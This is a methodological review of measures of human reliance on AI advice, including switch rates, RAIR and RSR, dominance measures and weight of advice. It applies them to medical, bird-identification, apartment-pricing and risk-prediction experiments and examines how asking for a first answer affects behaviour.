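| Pattern | Invented decisions | Scored on the final answer only | Schemmer and colleagues | Cabitza and colleagues |
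|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 44 | Appropriate reliance | No name | Beneficial reliance |
| 110 | 1 | Underreliance | No name | Detrimental under-reliance |
| 011 | 15 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| 010 | 10 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| 101 | 9 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
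| 100 | 6 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| 000 | 14 | Overreliance | No name | Detrimental reliance |
| 001 | 1 | Appropriate reliance | No name | Beneficial under-reliance |

Each name in the last column combines an adjective for the outcome with a noun for what the person did. "Beneficial" means that the final answer was right, and "detrimental" means that it was wrong. "Reliance" means that the person kept an initial answer that matched the AI's, and "under-reliance" means that they changed it. "Self-reliance" means that the person kept an initial answer that differed from the AI's, and "over-reliance" means that they switched to the AI's answer.

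"Over-reliance" therefore includes switches to correct advice, which others would call good use of the AI. "Beneficial" is also misleading, because it depends on whether the final decision was correct, not on what the advice changed. In the pattern 101, the AI gave wrong advice and the person ignored it, so the advice did no good. In 000, the person was already wrong, so the AI's wrong advice did no visible harm.

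Few researchers have adopted these names. Raees and Papangelis classify ten of the 22 experiments in their review under the traditional view, ten under the view of Schemmer and colleagues, and two under the dominance view.

### The formulas

Campagner and colleagues turn the counts into a long list of measures. The simplest is the *error rate in agreement*, the share of agreements between the person's final answer and the AI that are wrong:

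error rate in agreement = wrong agreements ÷ all agreements = (14 + 6) ÷ 79 = 25%

The hospital with the second opinions wants this number, but it needs something to compare it with. Someone who copied the AI every time would score 30%, because the AI is wrong that often. In the invented data, people's first answers had already matched the AI's in 60 cases, and 15 of those answers were wrong, which is also 25%. The advice produced 19 more agreements, but answers that agreed with the AI were no more likely to be correct than before.

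*Dominance strength* is the share of all decisions in which the person changed their answer, in whatever direction. *Dominance orientation* compares changes for the better with changes for the worse, on a scale from −1 to +1:

dominance strength = all changes ÷ all decisions = (15 + 1 + 6 + 1) ÷ 100 = 0.23

dominance orientation = (changes to right − changes to wrong) ÷ all changes = (16 − 7) ÷ 23 = 0.39

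Campagner and colleagues describe these changes as induced by the AI, which is doubtful for the two of the 23 that went against its advice. A related measure, *deference strength*, counts only changes in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Campagner and colleagues equate it with the switch fraction, but they divide by all the recommendations instead of the initial disagreements. In the invented data, deference strength is 21% and the switch fraction is 52.5%.

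Two more measures are odds ratios. *Automation bias* compares the odds of being misled by wrong advice with the odds of resisting it. *Self-anchoring bias* covers cases where a person's own answer was wrong, and compares the odds of rejecting correct advice with the odds of accepting it.

automation bias = (6 ÷ 94) ÷ (9 ÷ 91) = 0.65

self-anchoring bias = (10 ÷ 90) ÷ (15 ÷ 85) = 0.63

Each bracket divides the number of decisions with one pattern by the number of all other decisions. A value above 1 means that the bad outcome was more common than the good one. Campagner and colleagues write that automation bias equals 1 when RSR is 0, but by their formula it equals 1 when RSR is 50% and has no upper limit as RSR approaches 0. They treat values near or below 1 as no significant sign of bias. This standard is lenient, since 0.65 meets it even though people in the invented data gave up 40% of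 their right answers when the AI's answer differed.

These two measures belong to a framework for all eight patterns, but they barely use the confirmation cases. Deleting all 60 would only move automation bias from 0.65 to 0.61. The ratio still depends mostly on the counts of 6 and 9, which weakens Campagner and colleagues' claim that it has a larger effective sample than RSR.

The last measure, the *influence index*, is the increase in agreement with the AI from the first answer to the final one, corrected for chance. The correction rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chance agreement depends on how common yes and no answers are, which the invented data don't include. If they are equally common, chance agreement is 50%. First answers agreed with the AI 60% of the time, which becomes 0.20 after the correction, and final answers agreed 79%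 of the time, which becomes 0.58. The index is the difference, 0.38.

With balanced answers, the index is twice the rise in the agreement rate, so it is high when people move towards the AI, whether or not the AI is right. Decisions in which nobody changed an answer cancel out, so the 44 shared right answers and 14 shared mistakes that people kept affect the index only by making the total larger.

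### Four medical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied these measures to four studies in which clinicians gave a first answer before seeing the AI's advice. They report a total of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the group sizes they give add up to 314 clinicians. Most of the data come from the endoscopy study, in which each participant looked for bleeding or inflammation in up to 90 short video clips.

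| | Endoscopy | Spinal X-ray | ECG | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| AI accuracy | 80% | 78% | 70% | 80% |
| Agreement rate | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Error rate in agreement | 11% | 4% | 27% | 9% |
| Dominance strength | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Dominance orientation | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Automation bias | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |
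| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Clinicians in the endoscopy study used the AI less than their 81% agreement with it suggests. They changed their answers in only 8% of cases, and moved to the AI's answer in 7%, so they must already have agreed with it about 75% of the time before they saw its recommendation.

The X-ray study has the second-lowest agreement and the highest influence index. Its orthopaedists moved to the AI's answer in 19% of cases and away from it in about 5%, a net rise in agreement of 14 percentage points. Doubling that gives 0.28, close to the published index of 0.27. The advice also doubled their odds of a right answer. The study had only seven participants and 12 images, which is too few to conclude that AI has more influence on X-ray reading in general.

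The radiologists reading knee scans had a self-anchoring value of 6.94, which means that when they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer about six or seven times for each time they took the advice. That corresponds to a RAIR of roughly 14%. Campagner and colleagues conclude that the radiologists overlooked good advice too often, and suggest an information campaign about what the technology can do.

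Stubbornness is only one possible explanation for that number, however. Someone who switches to the AI's answer at random one time in eight, with no preference for their own answers when those are wrong, also has a self-anchoring value of about 7. The same person would have an automation bias of about 0.14, so the two numbers need to be read together, as RAIR and RSR do. The campaign might also achieve little. The radiologists' first answers were 79% accurate and the AI was 80% accurate, so copying the AI every time would have gained them about one percentage point. To gain more, they would have had to learn when to follow it.

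Some of the MRI results don't fit together. Automation bias is 0.02 for the whole study but between 0.06 and 0.22 in the four groups formed by expertise and type of advice. The influence index is 0.00 overall but between 0.03 and 0.18 in every subgroup. An overall ratio should fall between the lowest and highest ratios of its groups, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong. The self-anchoring result is more reliable because it is well above 1 in all four groups.

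Campagner and colleagues also report that explanations made self-anchoring worse in the MRI and ECG studies. Among novices reading ECGs, self-anchoring was 0.51 for the AI's diagnosis alone and 2.27 for the explanation. But those clinicians saw the diagnosis first, answered again, and only then saw the explanation. Anyone who was still wrong after seeing a correct diagnosis had already rejected it once, and would probably be hard to persuade even if the explanations were harmless. The MRI study allows a fairer comparison because explanations came with half of the scans. Self-anchoring was somewhat higher with explanations (4.19 against 3.54 for specialists, and 8.66 against 6.40 for sub-specialists), but the ranges of uncertainty overlap almost completely.

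### Shared errors and third answers

All eight patterns describe a yes-or-no question, and Casolin and colleagues point out that decisions with more options are harder to fit into them. Suppose a patient has pneumonia, but the doctor first says bronchitis and the AI says asthma. Both are wrong, so the code begins with 00, as it does for a shared error. But they disagree, so this is not a confirmation case. The doctor can now keep bronchitis, switch to asthma, or choose pneumonia, which neither of them suggested.

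The next table shows how the measures treat this case and some others, assuming that researchers calculate dominance strength from the three-digit codes and ignoring small effects of the chance correction on the influence index.

| What happens | Code | Switch rate | RAIR and RSR | Dominance strength | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no: person shares the AI's error, then corrects it | 001 | Left out | Left out | Change for the better | Falls |
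| Three options, both wrong and different: person keeps own answer | 000 | No switch | Left out | No change | Unaffected |
| Same start: person moves to the AI's wrong answer | 000 | Switch | Left out | No change | Rises |
| Same start: person moves to the right answer | 001 | No switch | Left out | Change for the better | Unaffected |
| Three options, only the person right: person moves to the other wrong answer | 100 | No switch | Lowers RSR | Change for the worse | Unaffected |
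| Three options, only the AI right: person moves to the other wrong answer | 010 | No switch | Lowers RAIR | No change | Unaffected |

The corrected shared error improves dominance orientation, because the person ended up right, but lowers the influence index, because the person moved away from the AI. Neither measure shows whether the AI contributed to the correction.

The doctor who keeps the diagnosis of bronchitis and the one who changes it to asthma both get the code 000, which Cabitza and colleagues would label "detrimental reliance." Under the traditional labels, both cases count as overreliance, even though one doctor rejected the advice. Only measures that compare the answers, such as the switch rate and the influence index, can distinguish the two cases.

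Switching to a third answer causes a different problem. If the doctor correctly says pneumonia, the AI says asthma and the doctor changes to bronchitis, the code is 100. This lowers RSR and raises automation bias, just as if the doctor had switched to asthma. The advice may well have influenced the doctor by shaking their confidence, but "reliance" is a poor word for switching to an answer the AI didn't recommend.

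### One experiment under different schemes

Casolin and colleagues compared styles of explanation in a task of this kind. Their 274 participants named the species of birds in 12 photographs, then saw the AI's suggestions, seven of which were right. Some people also saw which parts of the photograph had most influenced the AI's suggestion, some saw two similar photographs from its training data, and some saw those two photographs with the important parts highlighted.

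| | No explanation | Highlighted features | Similar examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 41.1% | 33.1% | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| RSR | 88.8% | 83.7% | 79.3% | 72.7% |
| Gain in accuracy | 7.2 points | 4.1 points | 7.3 points | 5.5 points |

Casolin and colleagues labelled all eight patterns under the traditional, appropriateness and dominance schemes, but scored their data only with RAIR and RSR, which they found easier to interpret. They argue that little is lost, because the two odds ratios in the dominance scheme measure the same effects on a different scale. A RAIR above 50% corresponds to positive dominance, and an RSR below 50% to negative dominance. The formulas above show that this is right for yes-or-no questions, but it holds only for the odds ratios. Using only RAIR and RSR also left out the confirmation cases that the dominance scheme names.

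The two measures give different impressions of the same behaviour. By RSR, the combined explanations look worrying, since people who saw them lost 27% of their right answers after wrong advice, compared with 11% for people who saw no explanation. By the 50% line, nothing seems wrong, since none of the four groups showed negative dominance. For positive dominance, people who saw highlighted features fell clearly below the line, while the two groups that saw examples were too close to it to tell.

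The 50% line is the weaker guide because it shows only whether one outcome was more common than the other, while a designer choosing between explanations wants to know how much each one changes behaviour. Casolin and colleagues also gave a score of 50% to people who had no cases that could count towards a rate, which moves the averages closer to the line they tested against.

### Does a shared mistake count as reliance?

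Schemmer and colleagues define their appropriateness score as a pair of rates, RAIR and RSR. Campagner and colleagues describe it as a single number that is 1 if both rates are perfect and 0 otherwise, and object that a score with only two possible values is uninformative. By that description, a person with rates of 90% and 80% would score 0, but under the original definition the score is those two rates. Campagner and colleagues also object that each rate uses only some of the decisions, which they say makes it harder to interpret and usually less precise. This objection is fair, but their own odds ratios depend mostly on the same cases.

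They have a stronger case for a measure that includes confirmation cases. In the invented data, RAIR and RSR would stay at 60% whether people corrected all 15 of the mistakes they shared with the AI or none of them, even though correcting all 15 would make people 15 percentage points more accurate than correcting none. If an AI's agreement discourages people from checking their work, the harm will appear in these cases.

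The pattern 000 looks the same whether the AI helped to keep the person's mistake in place or the person would have kept it anyway. Campagner and colleagues assume that the AI helped when they call this pattern "detrimental reliance" and link it to complacency. They criticise agreement rates because people may have agreed with the AI before seeing its advice, and the same criticism applies here. Their overall score is more careful than the label. When a person keeps an answer that the AI shared, the score gives credit only if their confidence rose in a right answer or fell in a wrong one.

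Calling 000 a *shared error* would avoid the assumption. Researchers could then publish the number of decisions in each pattern and let readers calculate whichever measure they need. For questions with more than two options, they would also have to report whether the first and final answers matched the AI's, because the three digits don't record this.

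## Numerical estimates, confidence and faulty explanations

Advice can influence people without making them switch answers. Someone pricing an apartment can move their estimate part of the way towards a model's figure, and a doctor can keep a diagnosis but feel more confident in it. The eight patterns record neither change. They also leave out whether the AI gave a sound reason for its advice.

### Weight of advice

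For numerical estimates, researchers often use the *weight of advice*, which Campagner and colleagues trace to work by Harvey and Fischer in 1997. It measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone expects an apartment to sell for $800,000. A model predicts $1,000,000, and the person raises their estimate to $900,000. They moved $100,000 of the $200,000 between their first estimate and the model's, so the weight is 100,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. On a yes-or-no question, every initial disagreement would have a weight of 0 or 1, so the average weight would equal the switch rate.

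The formula doesn't include the price the apartment actually sold for. The table keeps the same three figures and changes only that price.

| | Good advice | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Actual price | $960,000 | $700,000 |
| Error in the advice | $40,000 | $300,000 |
| Error in the first estimate | $160,000 | $100,000 |
| Error in the final estimate | $60,000 | $200,000 |
| Weight of advice | 0.5 | 0.5 |

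With the same weight, the good advice makes the person $100,000 more accurate and the bad advice makes them $100,000 less accurate.

Advice can also help when it is worse than the person's own estimate. If the apartment sold for $880,000, the model would be off by $120,000 and the first estimate by only $80,000, but the final estimate would be off by $20,000. The model's price would be too high and the person's too low, so the errors partly cancel. The ideal weight is (actual price − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate), or 0.4 here. It is 0.8 for the good advice in the table and −0.5 for the bad advice, which means the person should have moved away from the model's price.

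### Where the formula breaks down

If the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined. This is the numerical version of a confirmation case, and researchers have to leave it out.

Very small gaps are almost as troublesome, because they can produce extreme weights, and a few of these can dominate an average. If a person first estimates $990,000, the model predicts $1,000,000, and the person's final estimate is $1,050,000, the weight is 6. If the final estimate were $940,000, the weight would be −5.

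Many of these extreme values disappear if researchers *truncate* the weights, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. But truncation also hides people who deliberately move away from advice they distrust, and it can make advice seem influential when it wasn't. If people ignore the advice and their estimates drift at random, half of the weights might be 0.2 and half −0.2. Truncation would then raise the average weight from 0 to 0.1.

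Campagner and colleagues print the formula with absolute values, which removes the direction of the change. In the first example, someone who lowered their estimate to $700,000 would get the same 0.5 as someone who raised it to $900,000. Campagner and colleagues write that a negative weight shows that people discarded the advice, but their printed formula can't produce one.

The estimate also depends on how researchers combine the weights. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) summarises the same experiment in two ways. One drops rounds with gaps of less than five units, truncates the weights and averages them. The other fits a single weight to all the rounds together, so a round with a gap of 20 counts four times as much as a round with a gap of 10. If someone's weight is 0.2 in a round with a gap of 10 and 0.8 in a round with a gap of 20, the average is 0.5 but the fitted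 weight is 0.68.

### Taking the size of the AI's error into account

To find out whether people follow advice less when it is worse, researchers can group cases by how wrong the AI was and calculate the average weight people gave its advice in each group. The table shows two invented people with the same number of cases in each row.

| Size of the AI's error | Ana's weight of advice | Ben's weight of advice |
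|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 10% to 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Over 30% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Both have an average weight of 0.5, but only Ben follows the AI less when it makes larger errors.

The grouping depends on how researchers measure the error. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to price New York apartments with the help of a model. In the main part of the study, the simpler version of the model made its largest dollar error, $560,000, on an apartment that sold for $2.53 million. It overpriced another apartment by $541,000, which was 83% of that apartment's $649,000 sale price.

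Even Ben's pattern doesn't prove that he can recognise bad advice. Large AI errors tend to put the advice far from a person's first estimate, and Ben may distrust any figure far from his own. A fairer test would compare cases where the gap between the advice and the first estimate is equally large, but is caused mostly by the AI's error in some and mostly by the person's in others.

### Apartments that the model badly overpriced

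Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people correct a model's mistakes more easily if they can see how it works, in four experiments with a total of 3,800 people. In the first, they randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and its formula was either shown or hidden. The fifth had no model.

After ten practice apartments, each person priced twelve more. The last two each had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced both apartments much too high. The two-bathroom apartment was real, and the simpler model overpriced it by 83%. The researchers made up the three-bathroom apartment.

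On the ten ordinary apartments, people with a model were more accurate than people without one, and would have been even more accurate if they had copied its estimates. On the apartment with two bathrooms, people with a model were less accurate than those without.

Seeing the formula did not help people catch these mistakes. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw it stayed closer to the model's price of $1.5 million than people who didn't (p = 0.003). A rough calculation from the published statistics puts the average difference at about $37,000, which is small for an apartment at that price. On the apartment with two bathrooms, people who saw the formula made larger errors, but their distance from the model's price was not significantly different. This is puzzling, because an estimate between the model's price and the real price gets closer to one as it gets further from the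 other.

This experiment recorded no first estimates, so it could not measure how far the model changed people's estimates. The researchers first tried asking for each first estimate just before showing the model's price for that apartment. But people who could see the simpler formula gave estimates closer to the model's price before they saw it, probably because they had started using the formula themselves. In the third experiment, 999 people therefore priced all twelve apartments before they heard about the model.

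For the ordinary apartments, the weight of advice did not differ significantly between the simple model with a visible formula and the complex model with a hidden one. For the two unusual apartments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues again analysed the distance from the model's price instead of the weight of advice. This time, seeing the formula made no significant difference. They suggest that making an estimate first may have helped people notice the odd layout.

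The fourth experiment tested whether seeing the model's formula had distracted people from the apartment's layout. Some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and their estimates were further from the model's price than other people's. As before, people who saw the formula without the warning stayed closer to the model's price than people who saw neither. With the warning, seeing the formula made no significant difference, which fits the distraction explanation. However, both unusual apartments in this experiment were invented, so nobody can check whose estimates were most accurate.

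### Confidence when the AI agrees

In the invented data on yes-or-no decisions, people kept 14 wrong answers that the AI also gave. A change in their confidence might show whether the AI's agreement affected them.

In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to read descriptions of symptoms, choose one of three diagnoses and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. A synthetic voice then confirmed or contradicted the choice, and people answered and rated their confidence again. When the voice agreed with them, they changed their diagnosis in 1.2% of cases, but their confidence rose. When it disagreed, they changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases, and their confidence barely changed. The researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct, so the study can't show whether the extra confidence was justified.

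Something similar happens with numerical estimates. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite research in which people became more confident when advice was close to their first estimate, an effect that faded as the advice got further away. The weight of advice is undefined or unstable when the advice is that close, so a researcher who uses only this measure is likely to miss the effect. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also cite a study of pathologists in which an AI's agreement reinforced wrong estimates.

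Some experiments can't detect such effects. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) withheld advice whenever it would have confirmed a participant's first answer. In a trial run with ten students, nobody had changed an answer that matched the advice, so showing matching advice seemed redundant.

A rise in confidence may also come from taking a second look at the problem. Every case in the experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues included advice, so the experiment can't show the effect of a second look alone. The content of the advice clearly mattered, because confidence differed depending on whether the advice agreed or disagreed with people, even though they answered a second time in both cases. But agreement may have made people more confident, or a second look may have done so in every case and disagreement cancelled the increase.

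*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) includes people who received no advice, and their confidence rose less over the course of the task than that of people who did. However, participants rated their confidence for the task as a whole, so the ratings don't show how their confidence changed when the AI agreed with a particular answer.

AI advice doesn't always make people more confident. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that the average gap between people's confidence and the AI's shrank from 7.9 points to 3.0 after people received advice. An AI that agrees with a confident person but sounds doubtful might therefore make that person less sure. In 69% of cases in that study, people agreed with the AI both before and after seeing its advice, and a switch rate would leave out all of these cases.

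The overall score that Campagner and colleagues use gives credit for keeping a right answer that the AI confirms only if the person's confidence rises, which is impossible for someone already at the top of the scale. The radiologists who read knee scans scored 0.28, although the published figures imply that about 65% of their final answers were right and matched the AI's. In more than a third of all decisions, they must have kept a confirmed right answer without becoming more confident, and so received no credit. Campagner and colleagues compare the score with a chance level that assumes confidence is equally likely to rise or fall and never stays the same. This may partly explain why the radiologists appear to do worse than chance.

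### Right advice with a wrong explanation

An AI can give a bad reason for a right answer. In the maze experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, however, the explanation was a highlighted path that ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong, so checking the explanation also showed whether the advice was right.

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, varied the correctness of the AI's advice and of its explanation separately. Their 136 participants identified the birds in 12 photographs, first alone and then with the AI's suggestion and an explanation. Each participant saw three cases of each combination of right or wrong advice and correct or incorrect explanation. The explanation was a written description of the bird for some participants and three similar photographs for others.

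An explanation counted as "correct" if its photographs matched the species the AI had named, so three photographs of the wrong species could count as correct if the AI had named that species. An explanation counted as incorrect if at least two photographs showed species the AI had not named.

Morrison and colleagues calculated RAIR and RSR separately for correct and incorrect explanations. They call the differences *deception of reliance* (DoR):

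DoR for RAIR = RAIR with correct explanations − RAIR with incorrect explanations

DoR for RSR = RSR with correct explanations − RSR with incorrect explanations

combined DoR = √[(DoR for RAIR)² + (DoR for RSR)²]

The clearest result came from the 42 bird experts who saw photographs. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 57% of the time with incorrect explanations but only 29% with correct ones. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the published rates support this reading.) Their RAIR was 16 percentage points higher with correct explanations, but this difference was less certain (p = 0.10). Seeing three photographs of the species the AI had named seems to have made its advice more convincing, whether or not it was right.

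Among non-experts who saw photographs, RAIR was 26 points higher with correct explanations, and RSR did not differ significantly. But the published accuracy figures imply that non-experts identified about 7% of the birds correctly on their own, so very few of their decisions could count towards RSR, and the study had little chance of detecting a difference in it.

With photographs, the combined DoR was 0.32 for experts and 0.26 for non-experts; with written descriptions, it was 0.11 and 0.06. The combined DoR doesn't show the direction of the changes. The experts' 0.32 comes from a rise in RAIR and a larger fall in RSR, but it would have been about the same if correct explanations had raised both rates by 23 points, which would be an improvement rather than deception.

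Some of the incorrect explanations also pointed to the right answer. In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, but all three photographs in its explanation showed Tennessee warblers. An expert who had already recognised the bird would have good reason to keep their answer. This may explain part of the experts' higher RSR with incorrect explanations.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that experiments like this measure how accurately people and the AI decide together, not how well people understand the AI. Participants may simply have trusted the AI less when the photographs did not match its answer. This could not help them tell right advice from wrong in this experiment, because correct explanations came with wrong advice as often as with right advice. It could help with an AI whose explanations are wrong mainly when its advice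 is wrong.

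## Whether asking for a first answer changes behaviour

The switch rate, RAIR, RSR and the weight of advice all depend on the assumption that a person's first answer is the one they would have given without the AI. Anyone who applies these rates outside a two-stage study also assumes that people use advice the same way whether or not they have just written down their own answer, and both assumptions can be wrong.

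The first answer may be worse than an unaided answer if people make less effort because they know help is coming. It may be better, or just different, if they have learned from the AI's advice on earlier cases. The second assumption may be wrong because people who have stated an answer may feel committed to it and resist advice that contradicts it, or because the extra thought they gave it may help them notice when the advice is wrong. Commitment should make people reject more advice, whether right or wrong, while extra thought should mainly make them reject wrong advice, so splitting the results by whether the AI was right helps distinguish the two effects.

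### First answers shaped by earlier advice

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, had 1,156 people estimate the risk that defendants would miss court or be rearrested before trial, and 732 people estimate the risk that borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 cases. One group had no algorithm, another saw an algorithm's estimate along with each case, and a third gave an estimate, saw the algorithm's and then estimated again. Three more groups saw the advice in other formats. Each estimate was scored from 0 to 1, and someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.75.

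| | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Two-stage group, first answers | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| One-stage group, with advice | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Two-stage group, final answers | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People in the two-stage group gave much better first answers than people with no algorithm, although both had the same information about the case. These first answers were almost as good as the advised answers of the one-stage group. Green and Chen think the algorithm had trained the two-stage group. Their first answers improved over the 40 cases for defendants, and improved sharply after the first case for borrowers.

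Compared with people who had no algorithm, the two-stage group gained 0.032 for defendants and 0.056 for borrowers. Its rise from first to final answers was only 0.010 and 0.014. Without the no-algorithm group, a researcher would have used that rise to measure the benefit of the advice, and would have missed about 70% of the benefit for defendants and 75% for borrowers.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that people who had worked with a biased AI tended to repeat its systematic error when they later decided alone, and that a warning about possible errors reduced this. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* also notes that repeated advice could influence first answers. If a person has picked up an AI's error and gives the same wrong first answer as the AI on a new case, a two-stage study records it as a confirmation case. The switch rate leaves that case out, even though earlier advice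 caused the mistake.

There is less evidence about whether people slack off on first answers. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) based bonuses only on final answers but did not tell participants this, so that they would try equally hard on first and final answers. The good first answers in Green and Chen's experiment don't rule out slacking, because learning may have outweighed it.

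### Experiments that change the order

Researchers can test the second assumption by randomly assigning people either to see the advice at once or to give a first answer before seeing it, then comparing their final answers. In Green and Chen's experiment, people who answered first did slightly better. With defendants, they closed 60% of the gap between unaided people and the algorithm, compared with 46% for people who saw the advice at once. With borrowers, the figures were 82% and 68%. Both differences were statistically significant. However, people who answered first did not give the algorithm more weight when its estimates were better, so their advantage may have come more from the training than from better judgement of the advice.

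Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in yes-or-no predictions when people answered before seeing the AI's advice. After 14 practice cases, 531 people predicted whether each of 25 offenders would be rearrested within three years, with help from a tool that was right about two-thirds of the time. They disagreed with the tool's prediction 34.6% of the time whether they saw it immediately or answered first, and their accuracy was nearly the same (57.4% and 57.6%, respectively).

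Opposite effects for right and wrong advice can't have cancelled out in those averages. On yes-or-no questions, if two groups have the same agreement rate and the same accuracy, and the tool was equally accurate for both, then their rates of agreement with right advice must match, and so must their rates of agreement with wrong advice. A rough calculation gives about 67% agreement with right predictions and 62% with wrong ones, whatever the order. This result is based on more than 13,000 decisions, so it is good evidence that asking for a first answer sometimes changes very little. Tejeda and colleagues also found broadly similar reliance in their one-stage and two-stage experiments.

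The order did matter when the same people estimated the risk as a percentage. Those who answered first gave final estimates an average of 13.3 points from the tool's, compared with 16.1 points for those who saw the tool's estimate immediately. If answering first had committed people to their own estimates, they would have finished further from the tool's. Perhaps people who have to answer twice feel that they ought to change something, and a percentage is easy to adjust slightly. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and concluded that answering first can improve people's reliance without necessarily helping them tell when the tool's judgement is better than their own.

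The radiologists in *Who Goes First?* behaved more as if they were committed to their answers. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. An AI gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw this information with the X-ray, and the other eight saw it after recording their own diagnoses.

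Overall, the radiologists agreed with the AI 91% of the time when they saw its advice immediately and 89% when they answered first. Both numbers are high because most findings are absent from most X-rays. The difference is clearer for the findings that the AI flagged, which radiologists marked as present 71% of the time in the group that saw the advice immediately and 65% in the group that answered first.

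Comparing findings just below and just above the 60% cutoff also helps isolate the flag's effect, because the AI was nearly as confident about the first group as the second. In the one-stage group, radiologists marked 20% of the findings just below the cutoff as present and 48% of those just above it. In the two-stage group, the figures were 25% and 40%. The flag therefore seems to have had roughly twice as much influence on radiologists who saw it from the start.

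Radiologists who answered first revised 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. The researchers suggest that people find it tiring to reopen work they have just finished. The second step didn't make the task take longer on average, but these radiologists rated the AI's help with speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group.

On the findings with the most reliable ground truth, radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice were less accurate when the AI was right (94% against 96%) and more accurate when it was wrong (66% against 62%). Committing to a first answer should produce this pattern, but with so few radiologists the differences could easily be chance. The order also made little difference for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because radiologists examined these more carefully in either case. Of the urgent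 findings that the AI flagged, they marked 65% when they answered first and 67% when they saw the advice at once.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, found a much larger effect. Trainee teachers read 12 classroom scenarios and chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched those of an expert panel. GPT-4 drafted the written recommendations and Yan revised them. The advice was deliberately wrong in half of the scenarios. The main analysis covers 148 people who saw advice, about half of whom answered before reading it.

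When the advice was wrong, people who answered first were correct 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for people who read the advice first. People who answered first copied the whole wrong recommendation in 26% of cases, compared with 47% for the other group. When the advice was right, the two groups were correct 65.2% and 66.2% of the time. This looks more like the benefit of extra thought than commitment to a first answer, although the results are uncertain enough that answering first could have lowered accuracy by about ten points when the advice was right. Buçinca and colleagues also reported that people agreed less with wrong advice under their forcing functions, one of which was asking for a first answer.

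A plausible reason the order mattered so much to the teachers and so little to the people predicting rearrest is that the teachers received written recommendations rather than percentages. Unlike a percentage, a written recommendation can suggest how to interpret a case and direct a reader's attention to certain facts before they have noticed the others. In one of Yan's scenarios, a student rarely speaks in class but takes notes and completes the work, and the wrong recommendation treats the silence as a sign of low engagement. A teacher who has already considered the notes may be harder to persuade. Neither experiment varied the form of the advice, so this explanation remains untested.

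*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on legal judgements in which people who judged a case before seeing incorrect AI support were more accurate than people who judged it afterwards. Because the people who judged first had not yet seen any support for that case, the comparison shows that wrong advice makes judgements less accurate, but not whether a first answer protects people once they see the advice.

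### Switches that would have happened anyway

In a two-stage study, researchers can mistake second thoughts for the influence of advice. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, people who answered first changed 10.2% of their yes-or-no predictions, but their agreement with the tool rose only from 61.7% to 65.4%. About 7% of predictions must therefore have moved to the tool's side and 3% away from it. People switched in 18% of the cases where they had first disagreed with the tool and in 5% of the cases where they had first agreed. If second thoughts were equally common in both, they would account for more than a quarter of the switches to the tool's side.

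Some participants who changed their answers to disagree with the tool may still have been responding to it. Participants saw only a percentage, which the researchers converted into a yes or a no at 50%. Many people predicted rearrest at lower risks than that, so an estimate of 45%, which the researchers counted as a no, might have led someone to change a no to a yes.

Yan's results also suggest that many changes went against the advice. People who answered first went from right to wrong after wrong advice in 10.3% of cases, and from wrong to right after right advice in 19.5%. If these had been the only changes, their first answers would have been right 63.8% of the time before wrong advice and 45.7% of the time before right advice. But Yan swapped which scenarios came with wrong advice for about half the participants, so first answers should have been about equally accurate before both kinds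 of advice. The 18-point gap implies that people also corrected mistakes despite wrong advice, or changed right answers to wrong ones despite right advice, in about 9% of all cases.

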